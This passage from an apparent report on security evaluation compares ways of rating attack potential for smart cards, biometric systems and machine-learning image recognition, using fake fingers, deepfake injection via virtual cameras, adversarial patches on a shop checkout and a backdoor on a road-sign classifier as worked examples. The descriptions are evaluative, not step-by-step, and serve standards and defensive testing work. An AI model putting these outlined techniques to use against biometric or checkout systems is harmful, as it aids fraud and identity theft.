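The last column comes from ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers products such as checkout payment terminals. It counts a working day as eight hours and divides unattended time by three, so a computer left running for 24 hours adds eight hours to the attack time. A total therefore means little unless the evaluator says which table it comes from. Biometric products also have their own ratings. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) reports that a table for deep-learning image recognition was still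 a working draft in March.

### Keeping the ratings current

Smart-card evaluators also work from a shared list of attack methods. It includes cutting into the chip, disrupting it with light or voltage, measuring its power consumption, predicting its random numbers and exploiting software errors. Evaluators have to consider at least these methods, though they need not try every one on every card. The list makes the search less dependent on what a particular laboratory knows. Because the list is not complete, ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new attacks.

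Chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies compiled the list. An expert group, the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup, helps interpret the ratings for smart cards. ENISA says experts will need to revise the equipment categories as computers become more powerful and tools become cheaper. Because attacks can become routine, the time spent inventing a new technique counts towards its rating only until a date set by the certification body. A card that passed when the technique was new may therefore fail a later evaluation.

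The laboratory has limited time for testing. ENISA suggests about three person-months for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators can extrapolate from their results to attacks that would take longer, but they must justify the calculation. The developer can challenge a rating, and if the developer and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides.

Evaluators have also used the smart-card table for products it was not designed for, such as phones. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) explains that the table concentrates on physical attacks, whereas connected devices mainly face remote ones, for which the number of samples hardly matters. O'Donoghue chairs a group at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure devices, that is developing ratings for software attacks. The group lists AI agents as a new topic to consider when estimating how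 long an attack takes.

One of O'Donoghue's examples combines four vulnerabilities to take over a protected area of a phone's processor. Each scores 6–8 points for identification. ENISA requires a single rating for the whole attack. Adding the four scores to get 24–32 would count the same expert and the same computer four times. If one expert with standard equipment needed between one and four months in all, identification would score 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. Finding three more vulnerabilities would add only a few points, which helps explain why O'Donoghue says the method hardly considers attacks with several parts.

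### Deriving ratings from CVSS scores

Rating every newly published flaw by hand takes a lot of work. Malacario and colleagues cite a count of about 40,700 software vulnerabilities published in 2024, each with a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They tried to derive attack potential from the part of CVSS that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

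AV stands for the attack vector (how close the attacker has to get), AC for the attack's complexity, PR for the privileges the attacker needs, and UI for whether another user has to do something. An easier attack has a higher score. Malacario and colleagues drew a straight line from the hardest possible flaw, which they set at 24 points, to the easiest, at 0:

attack potential ≈ 24.77 − 6.37 × exploitability

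For example, a complex attack that works over a network, without privileges or help from a user, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22. The formula converts this to about 10.6 points, which is in the Enhanced-Basic band.

The formula gave the same band as an evaluator for 12 of 20 vulnerabilities from the agency's own laboratory, a higher band for four and a lower band for four. Overestimates are more dangerous because they could lead an evaluator to dismiss a practical attack as a residual vulnerability.

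## Biometrics: attack potential already applied to pattern recognition

Common Criteria evaluators have long experience with biometrics, a kind of pattern recognition. Biometric systems recognise people by features such as faces, fingerprints and veins, and many now use trained neural networks. A list of biometric documents from Common Criteria includes a security target for a login product from 2001 and protection profiles (model security targets for a type of product) that British, American and German agencies wrote between 2001 and 2006. As in the attacks on the checkout, the attacker shows a sensor something made to fool it.

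### Fake fingers and masks

In a presentation attack, someone tries to interfere with a biometric system by presenting something to its sensor, such as a gelatine finger or a mask. An impostor tries to be recognised as someone else, while a concealer tries to avoid being recognised. *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (ISO/IEC 19989, 2020) adds tests for these attacks to the Common Criteria method. It groups fakes made in the same way into species, so gelatine fingers made from one recipe are a single species even if they carry different people's prints.

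The standard leaves out some attackers, such as relatives who resemble the victim, partly because testers would struggle to find enough of them. It also requires evaluators to consider how easily an attacker can copy the victim's features, since people can't easily hide their faces or avoid leaving fingerprints.

BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021) rates attack potential in points. BIO-iTC is a group of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics that writes Common Criteria rules for biometrics. It based its points table on ISO's work and a European project called BEAT while ISO/IEC 19989 was still in development, so the points may differ from those in the final standard. As with smart cards, evaluators rate identification and exploitation separately and add the results.

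| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; longer: 8 | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 2; 2 weeks: 4; 1 month: 8; longer: 16 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 2; expert: 4; multiple experts: 8 | Layman: 0; proficient: 4; expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 4; critical: 8 | Does not apply |
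| Access to the TOE | Easy: 0; moderate: 2; difficult: 4 | Easy: 0; moderate: 4; difficult: 8 |
| Access to the victim's features | Does not apply | Without notice: 0; non-cooperative: 2; cooperative: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 2; bespoke: 4 | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 8 |

Access to the victim's biometric features is a factor that the general table lacks. An attacker can lift a fingerprint from a glass without the victim noticing. Capturing an iris or vein image requires a moment near the victim with a suitable camera, and a detailed 3D face scan requires the victim's full cooperation. The same step scores twice as many points for exploitation as for identification, so an attack that is hard to repeat is rated well above one that was only hard to devise.

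Suppose someone spends five days adapting a published recipe for fake fingers until one unlocks a certain phone, then posts instructions. With those instructions, a thief with no training can lift a phone owner's print from a glass and make a copy in an afternoon. BIO-iTC sets access to a phone at "moderate" for exploitation, because phones limit the number of failed attempts. The table compares this attack with a mask that takes a week to develop and another week to make for each victim. The mask also requires some skill, a laboratory-grade printer and a 3D scan of the victim's face. Where there are two numbers, the first is for identification.

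| Factor | Fake finger | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 + 0 | 1 + 2 |
| Expertise | 2 + 0 | 2 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the TOE | 0 + 4 | 0 + 4 |
| Access to the victim's features | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **23** |

A phone fails at every AVA_VAN level if an attack with fewer than 10 points succeeds, so the fake finger would rule out a certificate. The mask, at 23 points, falls in the 20–29 band, which still allows AVA_VAN.3. The general table would have allowed AVA_VAN.4 for the same score.

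### Measuring how often a fake works

A fake finger may work on one attempt and fail on the next four, so its rating gives only part of the picture. The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, part of ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), measures the rest with the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). This is the share of attack presentations that the system's fake detector wrongly accepts as genuine. Testers calculate it for each species *s*:

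APCER(s) = presentations of *s* accepted as genuine ÷ all presentations of *s*

If the detector accepts a gelatine finger 12 times out of 200, the rate is 6%. A related measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), applies to the whole system, where the fake must also match the victim's stored print.

ISO/IEC's *Detekce biometrického prezentačního útoku* (2024), the Czech edition of the same standard, also defines the error rate at a given attack potential. If P(s) is the attack potential of species *s*, the rate at level L is

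APCER(L) = the highest APCER(s) among tested species with P(s) ≤ L

The formula uses the highest rate because an attacker will choose the fake that works best. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species of fake. One system detects every fake of nine species but none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time.

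Suppose a laboratory tests three fingerprint readers with one species of fake at each of three attack-potential levels. A reader passes at AVA_VAN.2 if no Basic fake succeeds more than 5% of the time.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelatine finger (Basic) | 1% | 4% | 56% |
| Silicone finger (Enhanced-Basic) | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Custom-made finger (Moderate) | 56% | 28% | 1% |
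| Average rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Verdict at AVA_VAN.2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Rate at Enhanced-Basic** | **3%** | **28%** | **56%** |

All three readers have the same average, and A and B get the same verdict. A bank that expects Enhanced-Basic attackers needs the last row, which shows that fakes within their reach succeed about nine times as often on B as on A. But ISO/IEC 30107-3 makes reporting the rate at a given attack potential optional.

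A system can also achieve a low rate of accepted attacks by rejecting many genuine users. In one of ISO/IEC's illustrations, a system accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine attempts. With a different decision threshold, it rejects only 1% of genuine attempts but accepts 41% of attacks. Testers therefore have to report error rates for genuine users as well.

### Searching for an attack or counting successes

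Otsuka and Ohki (2016), in *Security Evaluation of Vascular Biometrics*, a presentation from the Japanese research institute AIST, contrasted the Common Criteria search for a working attack with the error rate measured under ISO/IEC 30107. They were concerned about the gap between best-effort testing, as in Common Criteria, and exhaustive testing. They asked whether a product is secure if the tester never finds an effective fake, which they called the realistic case. They recommended giving the laboratory as much of the product's internal specification as possible. The laboratory would use it to build a simulated sensor, which serves much the same purpose as a surrogate model, and would improve its fakes until the simulation could not distinguish them from live fingers before trying them on the product.

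They tested part of this approach on a finger-vein scanner they had built, using printed vein patterns from two people. They processed the images in two ways and printed them on either transparent film or thick paper, which gave four combinations. Two never succeeded, and the other two had error rates of 16% and 36%. These rates are rough because the patterns came from only two people. But a laboratory that tried only the two unsuccessful combinations would have reported an error rate of zero, and a Common Criteria tester who tried only those two would have found no attack.

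Like a pass, an error rate covers only the species that the laboratory tried. ISO/IEC estimates that current materials could produce tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not apply to a new material. Another laboratory might also get different rates from the same species, because the rates depend on the testers' skill in making and presenting the fakes.

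Evaluators can combine the two methods. For phones, BIO-iTC has the developer state a maximum IAPAR. The evaluator tries every fake in a shared toolbox of recipes without changing any of them, then tries to improve the most successful ones at similar cost, all within a week. The phone fails if any fake within Basic attack potential reliably exceeds the maximum. BIO-iTC (2023) suggests a rating for each toolbox attack, which evaluators may change if they justify the change.

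This rule is more lenient than usual Common Criteria practice. ISO/IEC describes a "golden fake" that repeatedly gets past a product that did well in ordinary testing. One such fake within the chosen attack potential is enough to fail the product. Under BIO-iTC's rule, a fake that works 3% of the time is acceptable if the developer's stated maximum is 5%. Testing for fakes is also optional in BIO-iTC's scheme, so a buyer has to check whether a phone's certificate covers it.

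### Forged images behind the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a forged image directly into the system. Suppose a bank's website asks new customers for a video of their face. An attacker installs a virtual camera, a program that the browser treats as a real camera, and uses it to play a deepfake of the victim. On a phone, the attacker might intercept the app's request for camera data and substitute the forged video. Such attacks are feasible because the customer, not the bank, controls the device.

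ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, proposes a rating for each combination of an injection method, such as a virtual camera, and a type of forged sample, such as deepfakes made with one program. The factors are time, expertise, knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's features and scrutiny. Scrutiny adds a total of five points if a trained operator watches remotely during both phases. If a guard stands nearby and checks thoroughly, the laboratory can treat the attack as impractical, regardless of its points on the other factors.

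The draft's bands are also ten points wide but correspond to different AVA_VAN levels. A product whose easiest successful attack scores 25 can meet AVA_VAN.3 under BIO-iTC's table but only AVA_VAN.2 under the draft.

For the "substantial" level, the laboratory spends 25 person-days trying at least ten types of forged sample and two injection methods. For "high", it spends at least 30 person-days trying at least 15 types and three methods. An attack counts once the laboratory has succeeded with it and reproduced it at least once. The product fails if such an attack is rated at or below the level of the evaluation.

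The draft does not use an error rate for attacks, so an attack that works twice in two attempts counts the same as one that works twice in 2,000. The draft requires at least 300 transactions by genuine users and recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them.

The draft excludes presentation attacks, attacks on other parts of the system and the evaluation of cryptography. Excluding cryptography leaves a large gap because, according to the draft, defences against injection methods usually depend on it. A product with badly implemented encryption could pass unless another evaluation covered the encryption.

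Comments on the first draft were due in June 2025, and ISO/IEC's project page still listed a working draft a year later. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC planned to publish the standard in 2027. The testing laboratory iBeta had by then begun testing products against the European specification that the draft builds on. In July, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* said the standard was still in development and would probably score attacks by complexity.

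### What carries over to other machine learning components

An adversarial patch is a physical artefact, like a fake finger, and evaluators could group patches into species by how attackers make them. One species would be patches designed on an unrelated detector, and another would be patches designed on a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. If evaluators rated the first Basic and the second Enhanced-Basic, the snack detector in the mock shop would have a misnaming rate of up to 0.5% at Basic and 5.8% at Enhanced-Basic. A shop would learn more from those two rates than from the claim that the detector "resists black-box evasion attacks".

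Biometric evaluators also consider repeated attempts, which phones limit. A checkout that lets shoppers cancel and rescan as often as they like has no such protection, so its per-attempt rate needs to be paired with a limit on attempts.

Other parts of the method depend on features of biometrics that many machine learning components lack. A shared toolbox is useful in biometrics because a manageable number of recipes covers the known simple fakes. An attacker who optimises a patch produces a new pattern for each model, and a different surrogate or starting pattern can change the success rate. A toolbox for these attacks would have to contain attack programs as well as finished patches, and evaluators would have to run the programs against each new detector.

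A phone's maker also controls the fingerprint sensor, and the user presses a finger directly against it, whereas a checkout detector may use different cameras in different shops, with goods at any angle. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, which would be a constant problem for a shop that keeps retraining its detector.

The attacker's goal is also simpler in biometrics. An impostor trying to unlock a phone has to match one owner, whereas a thief at a checkout might pass off any of 50 expensive wines as any of 200 cheap products. That makes 10,000 possible substitutions, and the highest error rate among them is much harder to measure.

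The point values in the biometric table may not suit other machine learning components, even where the factors still apply. In a hill-climbing attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts a sample to raise the system's comparison score, much as in score-based attacks on image classifiers. BIO-iTC suggests a rating of "multiple experts" for this attack, worth eight points, because the attacker would first have to break into the device electrically to read the scores. An attacker could skip that step with an online recognition service that returns scores to every customer. The ISO/IEC 25959 proposal, which includes face recognition in its scope, therefore cannot adopt the biometric table unchanged for deep learning in general.

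## Ratings proposed for attacks on machine learning

The working group that maintains the Common Criteria standards is writing an attack-potential table for deep learning. The planned standard, ISO/IEC 25959, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, mainly covers image recognition, including face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, but evaluators may also use it in other fields. Outside Common Criteria, risk analysts have proposed several other scoring methods for attacks on machine learning, which can give the same attack very different ratings.

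### Too many papers to read

Evaluators have to search public sources for attacks that might work on a product. In its proposal for the standard, ISO/IEC counted about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, 613 with "poisoning attacks", and 568 with "deep learning privacy". Only 57 had "buffer overflow", the name of a common software flaw. At ten minutes each, the papers on adversarial attacks would take one evaluator about 57 working days, and a low-assurance evaluation should take only a few months in total.

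The contrast with buffer overflows is limited, because evaluators can find buffer overflows in public vulnerability databases and have little need for research papers. Some of the 2,750 papers also concern other kinds of input, such as speech. At the two lowest AVA_VAN levels, evaluators don't have to know the conference papers.

ISO/IEC proposes that evaluators rate the attacks in the literature and set aside any that need a stronger attacker than the product must resist. The general table is poorly suited to this because it gives no guidance on deep learning. ISO/IEC also objects that the table's four levels (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High) don't match the three in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). The new standard will include guidance on converting between the two scales.

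Evaluators can rate a published attack only if the paper reports what the attack required. ISO/IEC suggests that researchers could state the value of each factor when they publish. Apruzzese and colleagues found in their review that few researchers currently provide anything similar.

### Translating research terms into factors

ISO/IEC plans to keep the five factors and redefine them using terms from deep learning research. Its proposal mentions four such terms but doesn't assign them to factors. The table shows where they might fit and what ISO/IEC would still have to settle.

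| Research term | Factor it could refine | What the standard would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box or white-box | Knowledge of the TOE | How to rate a white-box attack on a model whose weights anyone can download |
| GPU time | Elapsed time or equipment | Whether to count the hours or the hardware |
| Minimum number of queries | Elapsed time or window of opportunity | How quickly the attacker can make queries |
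| Imperceptibility | Possibly window of opportunity | Whether anyone is watching |

GPU time is the amount of work done by graphics processors, the chips that run most deep learning. An attack that needs 100 GPU-hours takes about four days on one processor or one hour on 100 of them. Under the general table, the four-day version would get 1 point for elapsed time. The one-hour version would get none for time, but might get 4 for specialised equipment if the attacker had to gather the processors. Evaluators use the combination with the lower total, so the rating would depend partly on how easily people can rent processors that year.

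Imperceptibility is harder to fit into the rating table. Researchers often try to make changes that people can't see, which makes an attack more difficult. If the table awarded points for this, an evaluator might overrate the difficulty of attacking an unattended checkout, where a thief can use a conspicuous patch. The draft standard on biometric injection attacks has a better approach, adding points for scrutiny only if someone is watching.

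### Three levels of risk

The proposal gives three examples of how a laboratory could use the ratings to choose which attacks to study.

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal image recognition that isn't critical to security | Black-box attacks by someone who knows little about deep learning |
| Significant | Automated checkout | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world |
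| High | Object detection for autonomous driving | White-box attacks by someone who also knows the defence |

At the low level, the laboratory would ignore attacks that involve training a model to produce the patch. This would exclude the attacks by the one-visit shopper and the regular customer, because each trains a detector at home. ISO/IEC assumes that such training takes more skill than a low-level attacker has. That may soon stop being true, because public software already automates much of the work and AI agents may automate more.

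For the checkout, ISO/IEC considers both hiding a product and passing it off as a cheaper one. The laboratory would spend little time on attacks that researchers had demonstrated only on digital pictures. This would save a great deal of reading, but it selects attacks by whether someone has tried them in front of a camera, not by whether a shopper could carry them out. The printed patches in the mock shop would count, although Na and colleagues had full access to the detector when they designed them. The patches they made without that access would be excluded because they were tested only digitally, even though a shopper could print one at home.

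For autonomous driving, the attacker knows the training data, architecture, hyperparameters and defence. The laboratory should look for attacks that have broken the same defence or a similar one. It should also adapt promising digital attacks to work across different camera angles, positions and lighting. This is closer to original research than to a literature search. If nearly all of an evaluator's attacks failed, as in the road test by Wang and colleagues, the evaluator would not know whether the car was secure or whether a better attack designer would have succeeded.

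### From conference talks to a working draft

The working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, began a general study of how to evaluate AI-based technology in April 2024. It uses that study, PWI 25240, to develop more specific projects, and ISO/IEC 25959 is one of two so far. Speakers presented early ideas at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Doha in 2024. Eight national standards bodies support ISO/IEC 25959, which ISO/IEC formally started on 18 September 2025. A month later, the project's lead editor, Naruki Kai of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, spoke about AI and security assurance at ICCC (2025) in Songdo, South Korea.

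In its *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked the editors for a first working draft by 21 November 2025 and other experts for comments by the end of January. In its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), the group invited experts to send further attack scenarios by 15 May and asked for an updated draft by 12 June and comments by 31 July. In June, ISO still listed the project in the preparatory stage. The committee, enquiry and approval stages normally follow before publication.

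The most recent source is the abstract of *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an ICCC talk on 1 October 2026 in Rome. The editors, from China, South Korea, Japan and the United States, were still developing realistic attack scenarios. The talk was also due to cover threats to large language models and AI agents, which go well beyond the image recognition in the standard's scope. A future project may try out the ratings on a model TOE, which could show, for example, whether two laboratories give the same patch the same rating.

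The table's point values do not appear to be public. The working group circulates its drafts to experts and partner organisations, so outsiders know which terms the editors plan to use but cannot yet rate an attack with them.

### Evaluating the rest of an AI product

The incubator's other project, ISO/IEC 26160, covers parts of an evaluation other than the rating of attacks. ISO/IEC plans notes on how to apply the existing assurance requirements and the steps of the existing evaluation method to AI. The assurance requirements specify the evidence that developers must supply and evaluators must check. The document may also add a class of functional requirements for AI. Functional requirements are standard descriptions of security functions, from which a developer chooses when writing a security target. If there were a standard requirement for detecting adversarial patches, buyers could more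 easily compare the security targets of two checkouts. The working group asked for a first draft by June 2026.

A separate study, PWI 25543, examines whether the concept of a TOE suits AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the existing concept describes an IT product on the customer's premises, which may not fit cloud services, AI or soft processors (processor designs supplied as code). Suppose the checkout sends its pictures to a model on another company's servers. That company could replace the model without anyone touching the checkout, and the evaluators would have to decide whether the TOE included the model, the servers or only the machine in the shop. The working group may redefine "TOE", expand the definition of "IT product" or both, which would affect the next revision of the Common Criteria standards. In March 2026 it extended the study by six months.

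Another proposal would use skills that laboratories already have. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes a modular protection profile for machine learning systems in general. Evaluators would carry out ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system as a hacker would. The tests would focus on AI-specific assets as defined in prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard that supports the AI Act. The abstract contrasts this approach with evaluations that concentrate on attacking the model itself.

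These assets presumably include the training data and the weights, so the tests could reveal whether an attacker can steal or replace a model. But a shopper could make a checkout charge the price of milk for wine by sticking a patch on the bottle, without breaking into anything, and ordinary penetration testing could miss this weakness. The presenters argue that their approach is a solid basis for certification, but the abstract gives no test results. By contrast, ISO/IEC 25959 describes conventional methods as often insufficient against threats such as adversarial examples and poisoning.

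### An average of five criteria

The one-visit shopper's patch is a useful test case for scores from outside Common Criteria. We assume that preparation takes several days and requires only public software.

The simplest score comes from Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), the work of a group that the French AI association runs with the cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber. It averages five criteria:

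technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) ÷ 5

Each criterion is scored from 1 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack, the reverse of attack-potential scoring. The analyst rounds the average to the nearest whole number. The one-visit shopper's attack would score 2 for time, because the preparation takes several days, and 2 for expertise, because public tools are enough. It would score 3 on each of the other criteria because it needs no special resources, inside knowledge or privileged access. The average is 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6, which rounds to 3, the easiest rating.

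An average can hide the one condition that makes an attack impossible for most people. Suppose the checkout's administrator could switch to a doctored model in a few minutes, without any special skill or resources. Access would score 1 because the attack needs administrator rights. If the other four criteria scored 3, the average would again be 2.6, the same rating as for an attack open to every shopper.

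The five criteria rest on the working group's judgement. Hub France IA calls the analysis "purely subjective" and tells readers to adapt the scales to their own organisation. It also warns that an attack that took a day three years ago may take less time now. The group rates harm separately, by averaging the effects on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability.

### Weights from eight experts

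In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), Bitton, Maman and colleagues set out to create a severity score for machine learning attacks similar to CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. They grouped the criteria under four headings: the attacker model and the attack's complexity, impact and performance. Eight experts then compared the criteria in pairs, judging, for example, which of two capabilities is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much.

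The analytic hierarchy process turns these comparisons into weights. Suppose an expert thinks the model file is three times as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data twice as hard as a similar public dataset. If the expert is consistent, they will also think the model file is six times as hard to obtain as the public dataset, and the weights will be in the ratio 6:2:1, or about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. When an expert's answers were too inconsistent, Bitton and colleagues asked the expert to revise them. They averaged the weights across the experts and calculated each attack's severity as a weighted average over its criteria.

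The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to obtain. Three kinds of attack ranked as most severe: evasion using only the model's labels, evasion using a surrogate trained on similar data, and extraction through queries. The one-visit shopper's attack is of the surrogate kind. These attacks ranked highly because they require little of the attacker, and the attacker model affected the ranking more than impact or success rate did.

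Agreement among the eight experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues describe as strong. The experts could still share a mistaken belief, because this figure measures only how similar their answers were. For example, they gave poisoning attacks low scores because the attacker has to write to the training set. Later results from Graf and colleagues suggest that this obstacle may be smaller for language models.

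### Multiplying by published success rates

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) combines an attacker's chance of success with the harm the attack would do. The system's owner picks an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers questions about what that attacker could do. FRAME converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the ones relevant to each attack. An impossible step scores 0 and makes the product 0, which avoids the problem with the French average.

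FRAME then puts these products on a logarithmic scale and adjusts them to run from 0 to 1, which gives a feasibility score F for each attack. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks and multiplies each F by a success rate R from published research:

L = F × R

The overall risk score combines both likelihoods with the impact I:

risk = 10 × I × [1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)]

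The maximum is 10. According to its description, I grows with the number and severity of the harms, but the printed formula multiplies the values of (1 − severity), which would make I shrink. Subtracting that product from 1 would fit the description.

Suppose the one-visit shopper's patch has a feasibility of 0.8 and an impact of 0.9, and the shopper cannot attack the checkout digitally. Hofman and colleagues reported a 28% success rate for attackers with no knowledge of the detector, which would give a risk score of 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.28 ≈ 2.0. The mock shop's rate of up to 0.5% would give a score of at most 0.04. Both studies concern shop cameras, although they defined success differently, and the choice between them changes the score by a factor of more than 50.

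FRAME takes its success rates from a database that a language model compiled from research papers. If no record matches the system exactly, FRAME uses looser matches and gives them less weight. A manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Even an accurate record may overstate the danger, because attacks often do worse on commercial products than in published tests, as the traffic-sign attacks did on real cars.

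As written, the formula also scales feasibility from 0 to 1 so that the most feasible attack on any system scores 1, however well protected the system is. FRAME can therefore help an owner rank the threats to one checkout, but its scores are a poor basis for comparing two checkouts.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware classifier and a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. The top threat to the review model, with a score of 5.984, was a fake buyer who submits many versions of a review and watches which rank highest. The researchers estimated that adversarial training would cut the attack's success rate to 30%, so they multiplied the score by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the original score already included a success rate. If that rate had been 80% and the defence had no effect, multiplying by 0.8 would still have lowered the score by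 a fifth. Replacing the old rate with the new one would avoid this.

The owners of the six systems agreed with the rankings, and three experts rated their overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. Both groups saw FRAME's results before giving their opinions, which may have influenced them. It would have been a stronger test if the experts had ranked the attacks before seeing the results. The experts identified one important gap, which is that FRAME has no question about how many queries an attack needs. An attack that needs many queries may be less feasible if someone is monitoring the system.

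### Four numbers instead of one

*RMF* (2024), short for Risk Measurement Framework, reports four values: the number of steps in the attack, the time it takes, the computing resources it uses and the damage it does. Its developers did not combine the first three, which measure effort, because they found no common unit for steps, seconds and megabytes. Common Criteria avoids this problem by assigning points to every factor.

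The framework's only case study is a backdoor attack on an undefended classifier of German road signs. The attack involved 21 steps and took 1,037 seconds (about 17 minutes) on a computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card, using 9% of the main processor's capacity and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Almost anyone could carry out the attack by these four measures, but none of them directly measures the difficulty of poisoning half of the training pictures, which the attack also required. Gaining that much control over a car maker's data would probably be much harder than running the program.

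The damage score adds up the losses in four performance measures, each between 0 and 1. *RMF* gives a total of 4.62, although the maximum is 4. The individual results in the paper add up to 3.89:

(1 − 0.06) + (1 − 0.02) + (1 − 0.02) + (1 − 0.01) = 3.89

The study classifies the attack as a critical risk but acknowledges that it has no comparable data from other attacks. The attack's step count is also hard to interpret, because choosing a trigger and training a substitute model could each count as one step. For the one-visit shopper, the framework would give a step count, a few days of work, the memory of a home graphics card and a damage score that depends on which pictures the evaluator tests. The evaluator would still have to decide whether these results describe a strong or weak attacker.

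### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal down into the ways of achieving it. The analyst adds up the effort for steps that are all required, and uses the lowest figure when any one of several routes will do. The table applies this method to a shopper who wants to pay the price of milk for wine, using invented but plausible times.

| Route | Steps | Total time |
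|---|---|---|
| Patch from an unrelated detector | Train a detector and design a patch (30 hours), print it (1 hour) | 31 hours |
| Patch from stolen weights | Find a second-hand checkout (10 hours), extract the weights (200 hours), design a patch (5 hours), print it (1 hour) | 216 hours |
| Empty milk carton | Hide the bottle inside (5 minutes) | 5 minutes |

The fastest patch takes 31 hours to make, but the fastest route to the goal takes five minutes and involves no machine learning. A developer who spent a year making the detector resistant to patches would not have made the theft any harder. The tree should also include success rates, because a patch made using an unrelated detector usually fails. If it works once in 200 attempts and each attempt needs a new patch, the expected time is about 6,200 hours, so a thief who insists on using a patch would do better to obtain the detector's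 weights.

Attack graphs apply the same logic to whole computer networks. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that finds every route an attacker could take through a network, to cover machine learning. MulVAL's rules specify what an attacker gains under given conditions. For example, an attacker who can reach a computer with a certain flaw can run programs on it. The extension adds facts such as where a model's training data are stored and whether the model is public. An analyst can then discover that a flaw in an unimportant file server would let an attacker poison the checkout's next update, which would not show up if each attack were rated separately.

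### Which shopper is the greater threat?

Scoring the regular customer as well shows how much the scores depend on what they measure. The regular's attack takes weeks, so it scores 1 for time on the French scale, and the other criteria stay the same. For FRAME, the table uses the mock shop's highest success rates for the snack detector and assumes the same feasibility and impact for both shoppers.

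| Score | One-visit shopper | Regular customer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ease, 1 to 3 | 3 (2.6 before rounding) | 2 (2.4 before rounding) |
| Bitton and colleagues' ranking | Among the most severe | Among the most severe |
| FRAME, 0 to 10 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The French score makes the one-visit shopper look like the greater threat because that attack takes less time. FRAME gives the regular customer about ten times the risk score because the regular's patches work more often. Bitton and colleagues' ranking rates the two almost the same. A shop needs a measure of effort to judge how many people could attempt an attack. To estimate its losses, it also needs the success rate and the number of attempts. Attack potential measures effort, so a shop will not be able to work out how much wine it is likely to lose from the planned table in ISO/IEC 25959.

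## Rating one attack, and what the total misses

Until ISO/IEC publishes its deep learning table, a laboratory that finds a working patch has to rate it with the general table. The regular customer's attack is a good test case because it takes some skill, repeated access to the checkout and a copy of the model. The points for the checkout attacks below are illustrative, since no laboratory appears to have published a rating for this kind of attack.

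### Two people, one patch

Suppose the person who designs the patch visits the shop every day for three weeks and photographs 30 items per visit as they are scanned, collecting 630 pictures, each with the shop detector's answer. Nobody can buy one of these checkouts second-hand, so the designer can't practise on a real one. The designer spends a few days at home training a surrogate on the pictures and adjusting a patch until the surrogate mistakes a bottle of wine for milk, then posts the pattern online. A second person, the copier, prints it and takes it to another branch that uses the same detector.

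| Factor | Designer | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Just under a month: 4 | An afternoon: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient, can run public attack programs: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public, only what the screen shows: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate, three weeks of visits: 4 | Easy, one visit: 1 |
| Equipment | Home computer and printer: 0 | Printer: 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **1** |

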